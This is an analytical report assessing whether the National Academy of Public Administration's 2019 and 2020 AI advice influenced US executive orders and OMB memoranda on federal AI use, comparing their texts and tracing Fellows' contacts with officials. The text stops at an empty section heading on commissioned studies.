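# The National Academy of Public Administration's influence on US executive-branch AI policy

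## What NAPA is and which federal AI policies are in question

The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) is an independent, nonpartisan nonprofit that advises governments in the United States on how to organise and manage themselves. It dates from 1967, and Congress gave it a federal charter in 1984. Its members, called Fellows, include former cabinet officers, members of Congress, governors, mayors, career administrators and scholars. Existing Fellows elect new ones. NAPA's *2024 Annual Congressional Report* puts the number of Fellows at more than 1,000.

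NAPA began working on artificial intelligence in 2018 and published advice on it for federal leaders in 2019 and 2020. Between 2019 and 2026, Presidents Trump and Biden and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued orders and memoranda on how federal agencies should buy and use AI. Whether NAPA's advice shaped those texts depends partly on its standing with the people who write them.

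### What the charter does and does not give NAPA

The U.S. Congress recognised NAPA in *Public Law 98-257* (1984), when it was already a District of Columbia corporation. One of the purposes listed in the act is "foreseeing and examining critical emerging issues in governance", which is broad enough to cover AI. Another is to assess present or proposed public programmes and policies and recommend specific changes to them.

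Section 17 of the charter matters most for NAPA's dealings with government. It requires NAPA to investigate and report on "any subject of government" whenever Congress or the federal government calls on it to do so, and the government pays the actual expense. No clause obliges an agency to request a report, to consult NAPA before issuing a policy, or to reply to a NAPA report. The current version of the charter, in the U.S. Code title *Patriotic and National Observances, Ceremonies, and Organizations*, keeps this arrangement in nearly the same words.

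An agency can therefore ignore a NAPA report without breaching the charter or leaving any record that it did so, since the charter does not provide for a tally of agencies' responses. Advice can lead to little action even when responses are published and it comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations on federal AI requirements to 19 agencies, including OMB. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that ten agencies agreed, three agreed in part, four took no position and two each rejected one of the recommendations made to them. By July 2025 three agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations.

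The charter also restricts NAPA, which may not claim congressional approval or federal authority for its activities, except by mutual agreement. NAPA may not take part in political activity or "in any manner attempt to influence legislation", and it loses its charter if it breaches the act's restrictions. Executive orders and OMB memoranda are not legislation, so on its face the ban on influencing legislation leaves NAPA free to advise the officials who draft them.

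Congress also originally required NAPA to report every year. According to a note in the U.S. Code, that requirement ended on 15 May 2000, though NAPA still publishes an annual report. The 1863 charter of the National Academy of Sciences, also in the Code, contains a similar duty to report on request. Under a 1918 presidential order, since amended, agencies may hire that academy without competition when they judge it the only source with the expertise and independence they need, an advantage the 1984 act does not give NAPA.

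NAPA also has no designated role in federal AI policy. GAO counted ten executive-branch groups that oversee or advise on federal AI, including the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. NAPA is a private corporation outside the executive branch. It does have a recognised name, many former officials among its members, and a legal basis on which any agency can request its help.

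### Panels, papers and commissioned studies

NAPA's work reaches government in several forms, and they differ a good deal in how likely an official is to read the result.

Standing panels are permanent discussion groups of Fellows. There were six in 2024, and the one on technology leadership is closest to AI. The Fellows choose what to discuss, and the audience is mostly other Fellows and invited guests. NAPA or a sponsor covers the cost. For example, the accounting firm Cherry Bekaert sponsored one panel's work on trust in government. A serving official can hear an idea at a panel meeting, but there may be no written record of it.

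A working group is a temporary group of Fellows, sometimes joined by outside experts, that writes a paper under NAPA's name. NAPA usually initiates the work, and it publishes material on good government in every presidential election year. Such a paper has no paying client and is addressed to federal leaders in general, who have made no commitment to read it. Money for this work is evidently tight. NAPA is trying to raise a $5 million endowment, intended to provide at least $250,000 a year, so that it can respond to pressing problems without "the constraints of project-specific grants".

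Commissioned studies start with a client, which normally pays for the work and receives the report. The Environmental Protection Agency and the National Institutes of Health have both hired NAPA for such studies. Congress can also require an agency to commission one. In the CHIPS Act of 2022, a law mainly about semiconductors, it required the National Science Foundation to hire NAPA to evaluate the foundation's new technology directorate. A client that requested and paid for a study has some reason to read it, so a commissioned study on AI would be better evidence that NAPA's work could influence policy than a paper NAPA wrote unprompted.

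In 2018, after conversations between OMB officials and NAPA Fellows, NAPA published a white paper on the organisational health of agencies, and in 2023 OMB asked it for an updated version. This work was not about AI, but it shows that OMB, which writes the AI memoranda, has sought NAPA's advice on management before.

### The orders, memoranda and statutes

Three kinds of legal text are involved. A statute binds agencies until Congress changes it. An executive order is a written instruction from the president, which binds executive agencies until a president revokes or replaces it. An OMB memorandum tells agencies how to carry out laws and orders, and OMB can replace it at any time; its number begins with the fiscal year, as in M-24-10. The main texts, with dates and status drawn chiefly from GAO, are these:

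- 11 February 2019: Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump launched the American AI Initiative, which promoted and coordinated investment in research and development. In force.
- 3 December 2020: Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*. It set common principles for how agencies design, acquire and use AI. In force.
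- December 2020: the AI in Government Act of 2020, which Congress passed inside a large appropriations act. It directed OMB to issue guidance to agencies on acquiring and using AI. In force.
- December 2022: the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023. It encouraged agency AI programmes and wrote into law the AI use case inventory, an agency's list of the ways it uses AI. In force.
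- October 2023: Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It contained more than 100 requirements for agencies and, as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148.
- March 2024: M-24-10, OMB's guidance on governing AI and managing its risks. OMB replaced it in April 2025. A companion on buying AI, M-24-18, followed in September 2024 and lasted about six months.
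- 23 January 2025: Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It called for a national AI action plan and told OMB to revise both of the 2024 memoranda. In force.
- 3 April 2025: M-25-21, on the use of AI, and M-25-22, on its acquisition. These replaced M-24-10 and M-24-18 respectively. In force.

In the AI in Government Act, Congress required OMB to issue guidance on acquiring and using AI. GAO found in December 2023, three years after the act, that OMB still had not done so. OMB issued M-24-10 the following March. Because OMB had to write such guidance regardless of who advised it, only particular contents of the memorandum, not its existence, could be evidence of NAPA's influence.

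The other is inheritance, because Executive Order 14179 called for a revision of the 2024 memoranda and their replacements built on the existing text. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, found that M-25-21 includes elements similar to those of M-24-10 but leaves agencies more discretion. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* makes the same point about continuity in its title. The stated purpose did change. In the White House's announcement (2025), the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". If a piece of NAPA's advice appears in both M-24-10 and M-25-21, it counts as only one match, because the drafters of the later memorandum were revising the earlier one.

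### What has followed since April 2025

OMB's list of its memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, has only one later entry with AI in its title: M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, of 11 December 2025. It carries out Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the large language models that agencies buy to put truthfulness and ideological neutrality first. M-26-04 adds to the April 2025 memoranda without replacing them, and a footnote advises agencies to check free open-source models against M-25-21 too. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also describes the new guidance as operating in parallel with Executive Order 13960 and the earlier memoranda.

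The orders of 2026 mostly deal with other subjects. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June, covers cyber defence and the most advanced commercial models. It provides for a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to those models for up to 30 days. A presidential memo from the same month applies to national security agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). On 29 September President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the preferred federal term for AI (Fox Business, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Anyone looking for traces of older advice in recent federal documents now has to search for both terms.

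As of October 2026, the rules for agencies' own use of AI came from the two statutes, Executive Orders 13859, 13960, 14179 and 14319, and memoranda M-25-21, M-25-22 and M-26-04. The evidence that the older items were still in force is good but incomplete. Early that month, the White House's AI page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still listed the orders of 2019 and 2020. The Department of Homeland Security's new AI directive took effect in September 2026, and Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, found that its added language on sharing code and models aligns with M-25-21. OMB's June list would not include a memorandum issued in the second half of 2026, but nothing in the directive suggests a successor.

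### Four tests of influence

The simplest test of NAPA's influence on a policy is whether its advice came first. Nothing NAPA published in 2020 can have influenced an order signed in February 2019. The advice also has to come early enough. Officials draft and clear an order well before the president signs it, so a paper published a few weeks before the signing probably came too late to influence it.

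The advice must also be distinctive enough to trace. Around 2019, many organisations were telling the government that its AI should be trustworthy and its staff better trained, so a policy with those aims is not evidence that any particular one of them influenced it. An unusual phrase, or an institutional arrangement that nobody else had proposed, would be much stronger evidence. If Congress had already required a provision, the statute is enough to explain it. In this report, a "resemblance" is a match between NAPA's advice and a later policy, which does not by itself show that the drafters knew of the advice.

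They could have heard of it only through some route, such as a Fellow on the drafting staff, a meeting with OMB, a study that OMB commissioned, or a formal comment on a draft. Some routes are easy to see. When the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, prepared AI-specific purchasing rules to take effect on 19 October 2026, it invited public comment. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the final language included changes some industry groups had requested. The case for industry influence there includes a request, a channel and a result, whereas a Fellow's acquaintance with an official establishes only a channel.

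The hardest test to pass is whether the policy text, or an official who worked on it, credits NAPA's work. Only such credit counts as documented influence. NAPA's own account of its impact does not count, because NAPA has an interest in the answer. A lack of credit is weaker evidence against influence than credit is for it, since executive orders seldom cite outside reports and the offices that draft them disclose little about their process. When GAO was reviewing federal AI requirements in 2024 and 2025, officials at OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy declined to meet its auditors, although the science office sent written comments.

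## NAPA's advice compared with the orders and memoranda

NAPA's AI advice for federal leaders consists mainly of a short book, published in April 2019, and an election-year paper, published in August 2020. The book came out too late to affect Executive Order 13859. The paper preceded all the later orders and memoranda on agencies' use of AI, so this comparison relies mostly on the paper.

### The 2019 book

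In early 2018 NAPA's board challenged the standing panels to do more work aimed at the public. According to NAPA's *AI and Its Impact on Public Administration*, the panel on technology leadership responded by forming an AI working group, and by that spring three groups had emerged, on the future of work, ethics and teaching. Each wrote a chapter of the book, which the National Academy of Public Administration (2019) released on 18 April 2019, two months after President Trump signed Executive Order 13859. GovCIO Media's *Exploring Impacts of AI on Public Administration* reports that the working group included the order in the book, ahead of the chapters.

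So the book almost certainly did not shape that order. The groups had been at work for months before the signing, so a draft could in principle have reached the White House, but the subjects hardly overlap. The order covered research investment, computing resources, barriers to innovation, training and America's international position. The book was written for public managers and the people who teach them.

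The chapter on work, by Karen Shrum of Ernst & Young and Lisa Gordon of Atlanta Habitat for Humanity, covers job loss and creation and gives advice on defining AI's role in an organisation. Alan Shark, who chaired the technology panel, and Anders Shropshire wrote the chapter on teaching. Their chapter came with a survey of public affairs schools and a proposed six-unit course.

The ethics chapter is the closest to later federal policy. In it, Priscilla Regan, a professor of government, and Karl Maschino, then GAO's chief administrative officer, argued that opacity was the root of the problem, because an administrator who cannot explain how an AI system reached its conclusion cannot properly answer for the result.

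### The 2020 paper

The paper, *Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda for 2021*, was the work of six Fellows with Shark in the chair. They addressed it to whichever administration took office in 2021. The full text is in NAPA's *Protecting and Advancing Democracy* (2020), a binder of election-year papers, and it groups the recommendations under five themes:

1. Build trustworthy AI. The government should establish one federal entity concerned with AI's social effects, and use the National Science Foundation's AI institutes to connect research with public policy.
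2. Use ethical frameworks to reduce bias. Every agency should have to implement such a framework. The Fellows also wanted a moratorium on facial recognition.
3. Share knowledge between levels of government. A joint mechanism should produce a comprehensive AI strategy, and federal programme money should encourage states and localities to adopt AI. In a survey the Fellows cited, 72% of state chief information officers had no policy on responsible AI use.
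4. Invest in research. Funding for unclassified AI research should rise by at least 50%, and the public should get more access to federal data.
5. Build an AI-ready workforce. The government should pay to train faculty, researchers and graduate students, and encourage research teams that include ethicists, economists and psychologists as well as computer scientists.

NAPA has given two dates for the paper. The original release in *Election 2020*, by Shark, Bergrud and colleagues (2020), is dated 25 August 2020, but NAPA's *Thoughts from Our Fellows* (2021) gives November 2020. Shark later wrote that the report came out in August. The November date may come from the launch of the whole series of action plans, which the National Academy of Public Administration (2020) announced on 29 October. The date affects whether the paper could have influenced Executive Order 13960, which President Trump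 signed on 3 December 2020. A paper released in November would probably have come too late, but 25 August was 100 days before the signing. Officials could have read about the paper soon after an August release, because MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, summarised all five recommendations the following week.

### The recommendations side by side

In the table, "already policy" means that the federal government had adopted the aim before 25 August 2020. The ban on facial recognition has its own row because its outcome differed from that of the other ethics proposals. M-24-10 and M-25-21 share a column because OMB based the 2025 memorandum on the 2024 one.

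| NAPA's 2020 recommendation | Order 13859 (2019) | Order 13960 (2020) | Order 14110 (2023) | M-24-10 and M-25-21 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One federal entity on AI's social effects | None | None | Interagency council under OMB | A Chief AI Officer in each agency and a council of these officers | Not adopted in the orders; Congress adopted part of it |
| Ethical frameworks in every agency | General goal of responsible use | Common principles for agencies' AI | Principle on equity and civil rights | Minimum practices for the riskiest uses | Later adopted |
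| Moratorium on facial recognition | None | None | None | None | Not adopted |
| Sharing with states and localities | Collaboration with industry, academia and allies | Federal agencies only | Guidance for states that run benefit programmes | Code sharing among federal agencies, with public release where practicable | Partly adopted |
| At least 50% more unclassified AI research | Research investment, no figure | None | General call for investment | None | Aim already policy; figure not adopted |
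| AI-ready workforce | Goal of an "AI-ready workforce" | Brief mention | Hiring and training across disciplines | Training and recruitment | Already policy |

The one clear case of later adoption is the ethics row, and it is also the row where NAPA had most company.

### One federal entity

The Fellows wanted a "single, authoritative, and recognized federal entity" that companies and agencies could approach for guidance or help with problems. It would focus on the long-range social, cultural and political effects of trustworthy AI, and the Fellows cited a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo in support of this focus. The White House already had a Select Committee on AI, made up of senior research officials, which the paper describes at some length. Presumably the Fellows thought a committee for coordinating research was the wrong body for social questions.

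Congress came closest to granting the request when it created the National AI Initiative Office through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The office was set up inside the White House science office to coordinate federal AI work and act as a point of contact for outsiders, which covers the part of NAPA's proposal about having a place to go. But it mainly coordinated research and had no power to issue authoritative guidance on AI's social effects.

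The same act provided for the National AI Advisory Committee, which the Biden administration set up in September 2021. Its remit included equitable treatment, civil rights and American competitiveness, so its subject matter is closer to NAPA's proposal than the office's is, but it could only advise. NAPA's *Managing Technological Changes* (2021) says that the committee and Executive Order 13960 "follow the recommendations" of the working group. "Follow" could mean that they carried out the recommendations or only that they came later, and the paper gives no evidence that they carried them out. The statute is enough to explain the committee. Taking credit for an act of Congress is also awkward for NAPA, because its charter bans it from trying to influence legislation.

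OMB did nearly the opposite, spreading responsibility across the government. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), its director, Vought (2025), told the head of every agency to "retain or designate" a Chief AI Officer within 60 days. The agency may give the job to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI. OMB chairs a council of the officers from the larger agencies to coordinate the development and use of AI in agencies' programmes. Nobody on the council is responsible for answering questions from companies or cities about AI's social effects. The council expires after five years unless OMB extends it.

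The newest body is a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported in October that it had 120 days to analyse AI's risks and opportunities. The task force is a single body with a broad subject, but it is temporary. It came six years after NAPA's paper, amid growing international calls for AI safety measures, which are a much more likely cause than the paper.

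### Half as much research money again

The 50% target is hard to check because the Fellows named no base year or deadline and did not say which budgets counted. "Unclassified" research is also a wider category than the "non-defence" research the White House reported on, since the Defense Department pays for plenty of unclassified work. Whether federal spending later rose by half therefore depends on the years compared and on what an agency labels as AI.

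The Fellows asked for a smaller proportional increase in AI research funding than others had already proposed. In February 2020 the White House announced plans to raise non-defence AI research funding (Vanian 2020, *What a Biden-Harris administration means for artificial intelligence*). The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress had set up, recommended doubling it for fiscal year 2021, in a plan that StratML reproduces. According to NAPA's own paper, the National Science Foundation was spending about $500 million a year on AI research and had requested $868 million for 2021, an increase of 74%.

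A budget request does not guarantee funding, because Congress makes the final decision. Federal AI funding got a boost at the start of 2021, according to *3 things to watch for in A.I. in 2021* (Vanian, 2021). Even a rise of well over 50% would fit the commission's advice and the White House's own plans at least as well as it fits NAPA's paper, so the spending figures could show that the target was met but not why.

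An appendix on the foundation's AI work includes its budget request and an ambition to fund an AI institute in every state, at a total cost of about $1 billion. Details like these probably came from the foundation itself. If so, NAPA's advice resembles federal policy at least partly because agencies told NAPA what they were planning.

The borrowing is plainer in the recommendation on access to data, which the paper lists under the same theme. The Fellows recommended increasing public access to federal data about a page after quoting Executive Order 13859's requirement that agencies do so "where appropriate".

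### Ethical principles and Executive Order 13960

NAPA's strongest case for influence is Executive Order 13960. In August 2020 the Fellows recommended requiring all departments and agencies to implement ethical frameworks for AI. That December the president issued the order, which gave civilian agencies a common set of AI principles. M-25-21 still requires the council of Chief AI Officers to advance those principles.

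By then, several other bodies had already adopted or proposed AI principles. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its principles in May 2019 with American backing. In January 2020 the White House published ten draft principles for regulating AI in the private sector, which the NAPA paper lists. In February 2020 the Defense Department adopted five principles for its own AI, which was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Fellows presented these as a model. Executive Order 13960 calls for AI that is "responsible and traceable" and "accurate, reliable, and effective", which is much like the Defense Department's wording. NAPA's contribution was to suggest extending such principles to every agency, but a White House official who knew the department's list could have thought of that independently.

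The paper's ethics section contains more distinctive suggestions, such as using the American Society for Public Administration's code of ethics and working with the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, on ethics training. If either had appeared in the order, it would have suggested that the paper had some influence, but neither did. The order also left out the moratorium on facial recognition, although some cities had banned police use of the technology.

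In *Artificial Intelligence in Government and the Presidential Transition*, a Nextgov article dated 5 December 2020, Shark urged the incoming Biden administration to build on what President Trump had done and singled out the order of February 2019 as particularly important. He listed his group's recommendations as work still to do, including a federal commitment to ethical principles, but did not mention the order on that subject signed two days earlier. He may well have finished the article before the signing, so the omission proves little. But it suggests that he did not know the order was coming, which would be odd if its drafters had been working with his group.

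About a year later, a report by NAPA's staff described the order as encouraging agencies to use AI within the "ethical boundaries and legal framework" of Executive Order 13859. By this account, existing government policy is enough to explain the order's origin.

### Bias after 2020

President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023) matches the paper's language on bias more closely than any other federal text. Its fourth principle commits the administration to equity and civil rights in AI policy, and gives hiring, housing and healthcare as examples of where AI had deepened discrimination. The order cites three earlier documents that it builds on, all from the executive branch: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the AI Risk Management Framework and an earlier order on racial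 equity.

M-25-21 retains part of this. It requires agencies to mitigate unlawful discrimination and, where relevant, to describe what their data contain about groups that federal law protects. OMB says it is following a statute here too, the AI in Government Act.

"Bias" has since acquired another meaning in federal policy. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* explains that M-26-04, the December 2025 memorandum, requires agencies to obtain documentation from AI vendors that includes scores on tests of accuracy and bias. OMB is most concerned with political bias in this memorandum, whereas the Fellows of 2020 were worried about racism, misogyny and homophobia, so there is hardly any agreement behind the two documents' use of the same word.

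### Workforce and the states

The shared term "AI-ready" is also weak evidence of NAPA's influence. It appears in the name of NAPA's working group and in the M-25-21 section heading "Enabling an AI-Ready Federal Workforce", but training an AI-ready workforce was already one of the five goals of Executive Order 13859, according to the Fellows' own summary of that order. Others were giving similar advice at the time. *More Than Meets AI*, which the IBM Center for The Business of Government wrote with the Partnership for Public Service, argued that federal workers would need new technical and social skills. For staff training, M-25-21 refers to another statute, the AI Training Act.

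NAPA's advice matches Executive Order 14110 slightly better on the mix of skills. The Fellows wanted AI research teams to draw on philosophy, law-like fields such as ethics, and the social sciences. In the order, the administration promised to recruit AI professionals across "technology, policy, managerial, procurement, regulatory, ethical, governance, and legal fields". These were people who would run and regulate AI inside the government, however, rather than researchers.

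Sharing with states and localities is the theme most characteristic of NAPA, which advises all levels of government, but federal policy did little to act on it. Executive Order 14110 lists groups whose views agencies should take into account, including industry, academia, labour unions and foreign allies, but not state and local governments. Elsewhere, the order does provide for guidance to states that use automated systems in benefit programmes. M-25-21 requires agencies to share custom-built AI code with one another and, where practicable, to publish it as open-source software. A city could use the published code, but this falls far short of the joint strategy the Fellows had in mind, or of federal money for local adoption.

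### What OMB required that NAPA had not proposed

OMB's memoranda rely mainly on four tools: AI use case inventories, Chief AI Officers, minimum risk practices and waivers. If NAPA had proposed them first, that would be much stronger evidence of its influence than anything in the table. The 2020 paper does not propose inventories, Chief AI Officers or waivers.

Brookings traces AI inventories and risk-based principles to the two orders of President Trump's first term. NAPA's paper describes AI projects at agencies such as NASA and the Department of Agriculture, but it does not suggest that agencies keep and publish lists of their own. A more likely outside model for the inventories is the count of AI uses across the government that Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, published in September 2020. It found that 45% of the agencies studied had experimented with AI,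 and it ranked them by number of uses, with the Office of Justice Programs first at 12 and the Securities and Exchange Commission next at 10.

Chief AI Officers became a general requirement under President Biden. The Trump administration kept them, according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*. The same article explains that M-25-21 merged M-24-10's separate categories for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety into a single "high-impact" category. The 2020 paper does not sort AI uses by risk. It includes the question of which risks are acceptable but does not answer it.

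NAPA has offered some advice on minimum risk practices through Regan and Maschino, who wrote about ethics for the 2019 book. Their slides for the book's launch, in NAPA's *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Public Administration* (2019), are mostly questions for administrators about how to test an AI system for discrimination before using it, how often to audit it afterwards, what to tell the people affected, and how those people can complain. The slides also recommend documenting risk analyses and settling in the contract who owns the information that an AI system creates.

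Six years later M-25-21 required agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment, document an assessment of its effects and monitor its performance. It also advised them to write contracts that protect the government's rights in its data. The order of steps is much the same, and this is the closest resemblance in substance between NAPA's work and OMB's rules. But testing, auditing and redress are standard tools in privacy and government accountability work, and OMB tells agencies to draw on their privacy impact assessments, which long predate its AI guidance. The slides also only pose questions, while OMB gives agencies a year to meet its requirements and tells them to stop using any high-impact system that fails to comply.

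NAPA's work has no counterpart to the waivers in M-25-21. Its advice is not binding, so it needs no procedure for exceptions. Under M-25-21, a Chief AI Officer may waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

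An agency needs a waiver only if its system is high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Regan and Maschino's questions about discrimination applied to any AI system that an agency used in making decisions about individuals, whether or not it was high-impact.

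## Fellows, meetings and commissioned studies

NAPA's advice could influence a policy only if it reached the people drafting that policy. One White House official who worked on AI attended a NAPA event in April 2019.

### The April 2019 forum

Lynne Parker, then assistant director for AI in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the keynote address at the forum where NAPA launched its 2019 book. According to NAPA's press release, she spoke about current AI uses and trends in the federal government.

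Parker was well placed to act on anything she learned at the forum. *Dr. Lynne E. Parker*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, credits her with leading national AI policy at the science office from 2018 to 2022, including policies on the federal use of AI. She was therefore at the White House when President Trump signed Executive Order 13960. She also became the founding director of the National AI Initiative Office, which partly matched the single federal entity that NAPA had asked for.

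At the forum, though, the information went from the White House to NAPA. The press release mentions a speech by Parker but no advice to her. She may well have talked with Fellows or taken home a copy of the book, but she could not have learned of the 2020 recommendations, which came sixteen months later. A case for influence through Parker would need evidence of later contact, such as a meeting about the paper. She does not appear to have been a Fellow either, since CNAS lists her fellowships in three scientific societies but none at NAPA.

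### Fellows who held government posts

Many of the Fellows who have worked at OMB were elected because of what they had done in government, so their number is weak evidence of NAPA's influence. A nominating committee reviews each candidate's contributions to public administration before the vote. Denice Ross of the Federation of American Scientists became a Fellow in 2026, and the federation describes election as recognition of lifetime contributions to public service. To assess influence, it is more useful to identify who was already a Fellow, and in a relevant post, while officials were drafting a particular policy.

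Margie Graves was deputy federal chief information officer at OMB from March 2016 to December 2019, and acting chief for part of that time, according to GovConWire's *Margie Graves Named Senior Fellow at IBM Government Business Center* (2021). NAPA's *Margaret Graves* dates her membership from 2019. NAPA announced that year's class on 16 September, and Graves left OMB on 31 December, so she was a Fellow in office for only about three and a half months. President Trump signed Executive Order 13859 on AI seven months before the announcement and Executive Order 13960 eleven months after she left. Her most visible work for NAPA came later, when she co-chaired its nominating committee in 2023 and 2024.

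Michael Wooten may have had a longer overlap. Polit (2019) named him among the new Fellows of 2019, when he headed federal procurement policy at OMB. If he still had that job in December 2020, when the president signed an order that covers how agencies acquire AI, he would be the most likely link inside OMB. But he was not one of the paper's six authors, and his job title does not show that he worked on the order or had read the paper.

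Maria Roat succeeded Graves as deputy federal CIO in May 2020, according to GovConWire's *SBA Official Maria Roat Takes Deputy Federal CIO Role* (2020), and held the post until 2022, according to NAPA's *Maria Roat*. She was therefore at OMB when Executive Order 13960 was signed, but the National Academy of Public Administration (2021) did not announce her election as a fellow until ten months later. The White House and OMB issued none of the main AI orders or memoranda during the rest of her time there.

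Suzette Kent was the federal chief information officer from 2018 to July 2020, according to IAPP's *Suzette Kent*, and Clare Martorana held the post under President Biden. Neither is in the class of 35 Fellows that the National Academy of Public Administration (2022) announced, or in the classes of 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and neither are OMB's deputy directors for management. Those lists don't show whether any of them was elected before 2021, which leaves more doubt about Kent than about Martorana. Even if Kent was a Fellow, she left office the month before NAPA released its paper.

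The National Academy of Public Administration (2023) announced on 2 October 2023 that it had elected Alan Estevez, an under secretary of commerce, as a Fellow. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 four weeks later, so Estevez was a Fellow for too little of the drafting for his election to matter much. His bureau also dealt with export controls, not with how agencies use AI.

The National Academy of Public Administration (2024) elected Charles Romine and Laura Stanton as Fellows on 1 October 2024, after both of that year's OMB memoranda. Romine was at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Stanton worked on technology purchasing at the General Services Administration. They could still have held government jobs when OMB replaced the memoranda in April 2025, though neither worked at OMB when elected. Katy Kale, a former deputy administrator of the General Services Administration,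 and Kshemendra Paul, a former federal chief architect, had already left those jobs when the National Academy of Public Administration (2025) announced their class of Fellows.

### The people who wrote the 2020 paper

Those who wrote the paper had the best reason to promote it, but most of them worked outside the federal government. Erik Bergrud, James Hendler, Theresa Pardo and Kaye Husbands Fealing all had university posts. DeMerritt (2019), in *Kaye Husbands Fealing Elected NAPA Fellow; Keynotes AAAS Fellowship Program*, identified Husbands Fealing as chair of public policy at Georgia Tech. Doug Robinson is executive director of the association of state chief information officers, which gives him better contacts in state governments than in the White House.

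Hendler, a computer scientist, had the most federal experience of the four academics. According to NAPA's *James Hendler*, he managed research at the Defense Department's research agency from 1999 to 2001 and worked with the White House science office on the open-data site Data.gov from 2012 to 2015. Both jobs ended before he became a Fellow in 2018. In 2020 he sat on advisory committees for the Department of Homeland Security and for a national laboratory. He could have mentioned the paper to officials he met there, but neither committee was responsible for government-wide AI rules.

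Bergrud, Hendler and Pardo (2020), who co-wrote the paper, answered questions on ethics, training and service delivery in *Virtual Roundtable on Making Government AI Ready*. The roundtable is dated 30 November 2020, three days before the president signed Executive Order 13960. Bergrud repeated the paper's suggestions on ethics but did not mention that an order on the subject was about to appear. This is only weak evidence that he did not know about the order, since people who know of an unsigned order may have to keep quiet, but Shark also did not mention it in an article a few days later.

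The roundtable also gives reason to doubt that Fellows reliably spread NAPA's advice, since Hendler's views in 2020 differed from the paper's. The paper had called for federal spending on an AI-ready workforce. When asked how to develop one, Hendler replied that "it is unclear to me we need to do very much", because most employees would meet AI as a feature of software they already used. He also doubted that unintended bias in AI needed special governance. In a collection of Fellows' advice that NAPA published a year later, however, he urged leaders to educate themselves and their staff before doing anything else.

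### Panel meetings around the 2024 memoranda

The fullest list of contacts between NAPA and officials covers fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), when President Biden issued his order and OMB issued both of its 2024 memoranda.

NAPA's annual report for that year describes two sessions that the technology panel held on AI leadership and governance. The first, on 3 November 2023, came a few days after President Biden signed the order. The second, on 9 July 2024, came more than three months after M-24-10, and its listed speakers were from state government, nonprofits and consulting. The panel also worked with the publisher GovExec on an eight-part online series about AI in the public sector, with mostly Fellows as speakers. An episode on ethics and AI governance appeared on 13 November 2023, early enough for someone at OMB to have watched it before finishing M-24-10, though it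 was available to anyone online.

In March 2024, the month OMB issued M-24-10, OMB staff attended a meeting of NAPA's panel on executive organisation to present the Federal Program Inventory, a catalogue of government programmes. The same panel had heard about AI a month earlier from Taka Ariga, chief data scientist at GAO, which does not write agencies' AI rules. One of the technology panel's co-chairs also went to a White House briefing that year, but it was about public service.

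NAPA's panels sometimes advise agencies as well as hear from officials. In April 2024 the panel on the public service sent the Office of Personnel Management a formal proposal on an early-career recruitment programme. GAO's climate staff asked two other panels to help review draft legislation. NAPA included both in its annual report, which is partly meant to impress Congress and donors and so would be expected to mention such work. The report describes no similar proposal to OMB on AI, and no request from OMB for one.

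### What OMB asked NAPA to do

NAPA's work on organisational health is a good example of an OMB request. *Strengthening Organizational Health and Performance in Government*, a 2018 white paper that followed talks between OMB officials and Fellows, offered a framework for the subject. In 2023, OMB wanted the framework updated for new ways of working. A new study team completed the update in September 2024 with *Ensuring Excellence*, a guide for agency leaders and managers that also recommends actions for OMB. The annual report names OMB as the organisation behind the study.

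NAPA's AI working group also began in 2018. *Tackling AI and Robotics at NAPA* (Shark, 2018) describes a meeting on 6 March at which Fellows and some outside experts began to identify issues and plan what to produce, possibly including white papers, blog posts and webinars. Their concerns ranged from data quality to AI's effect on democracy. The paper mentions no conversations with OMB and no agency that wanted the results.

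The contrast is more telling because, when OMB made its request in 2023, it was overdue with the AI guidance that Congress had required in 2020. It had used NAPA's work before and was about to use it again, yet it asked for help with organisational health. An official could still have phoned a Fellow about AI without anyone recording it. But the conversations that preceded the 2018 white paper were also informal, and NAPA mentioned them in its annual report six years later.

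### The commissioned studies

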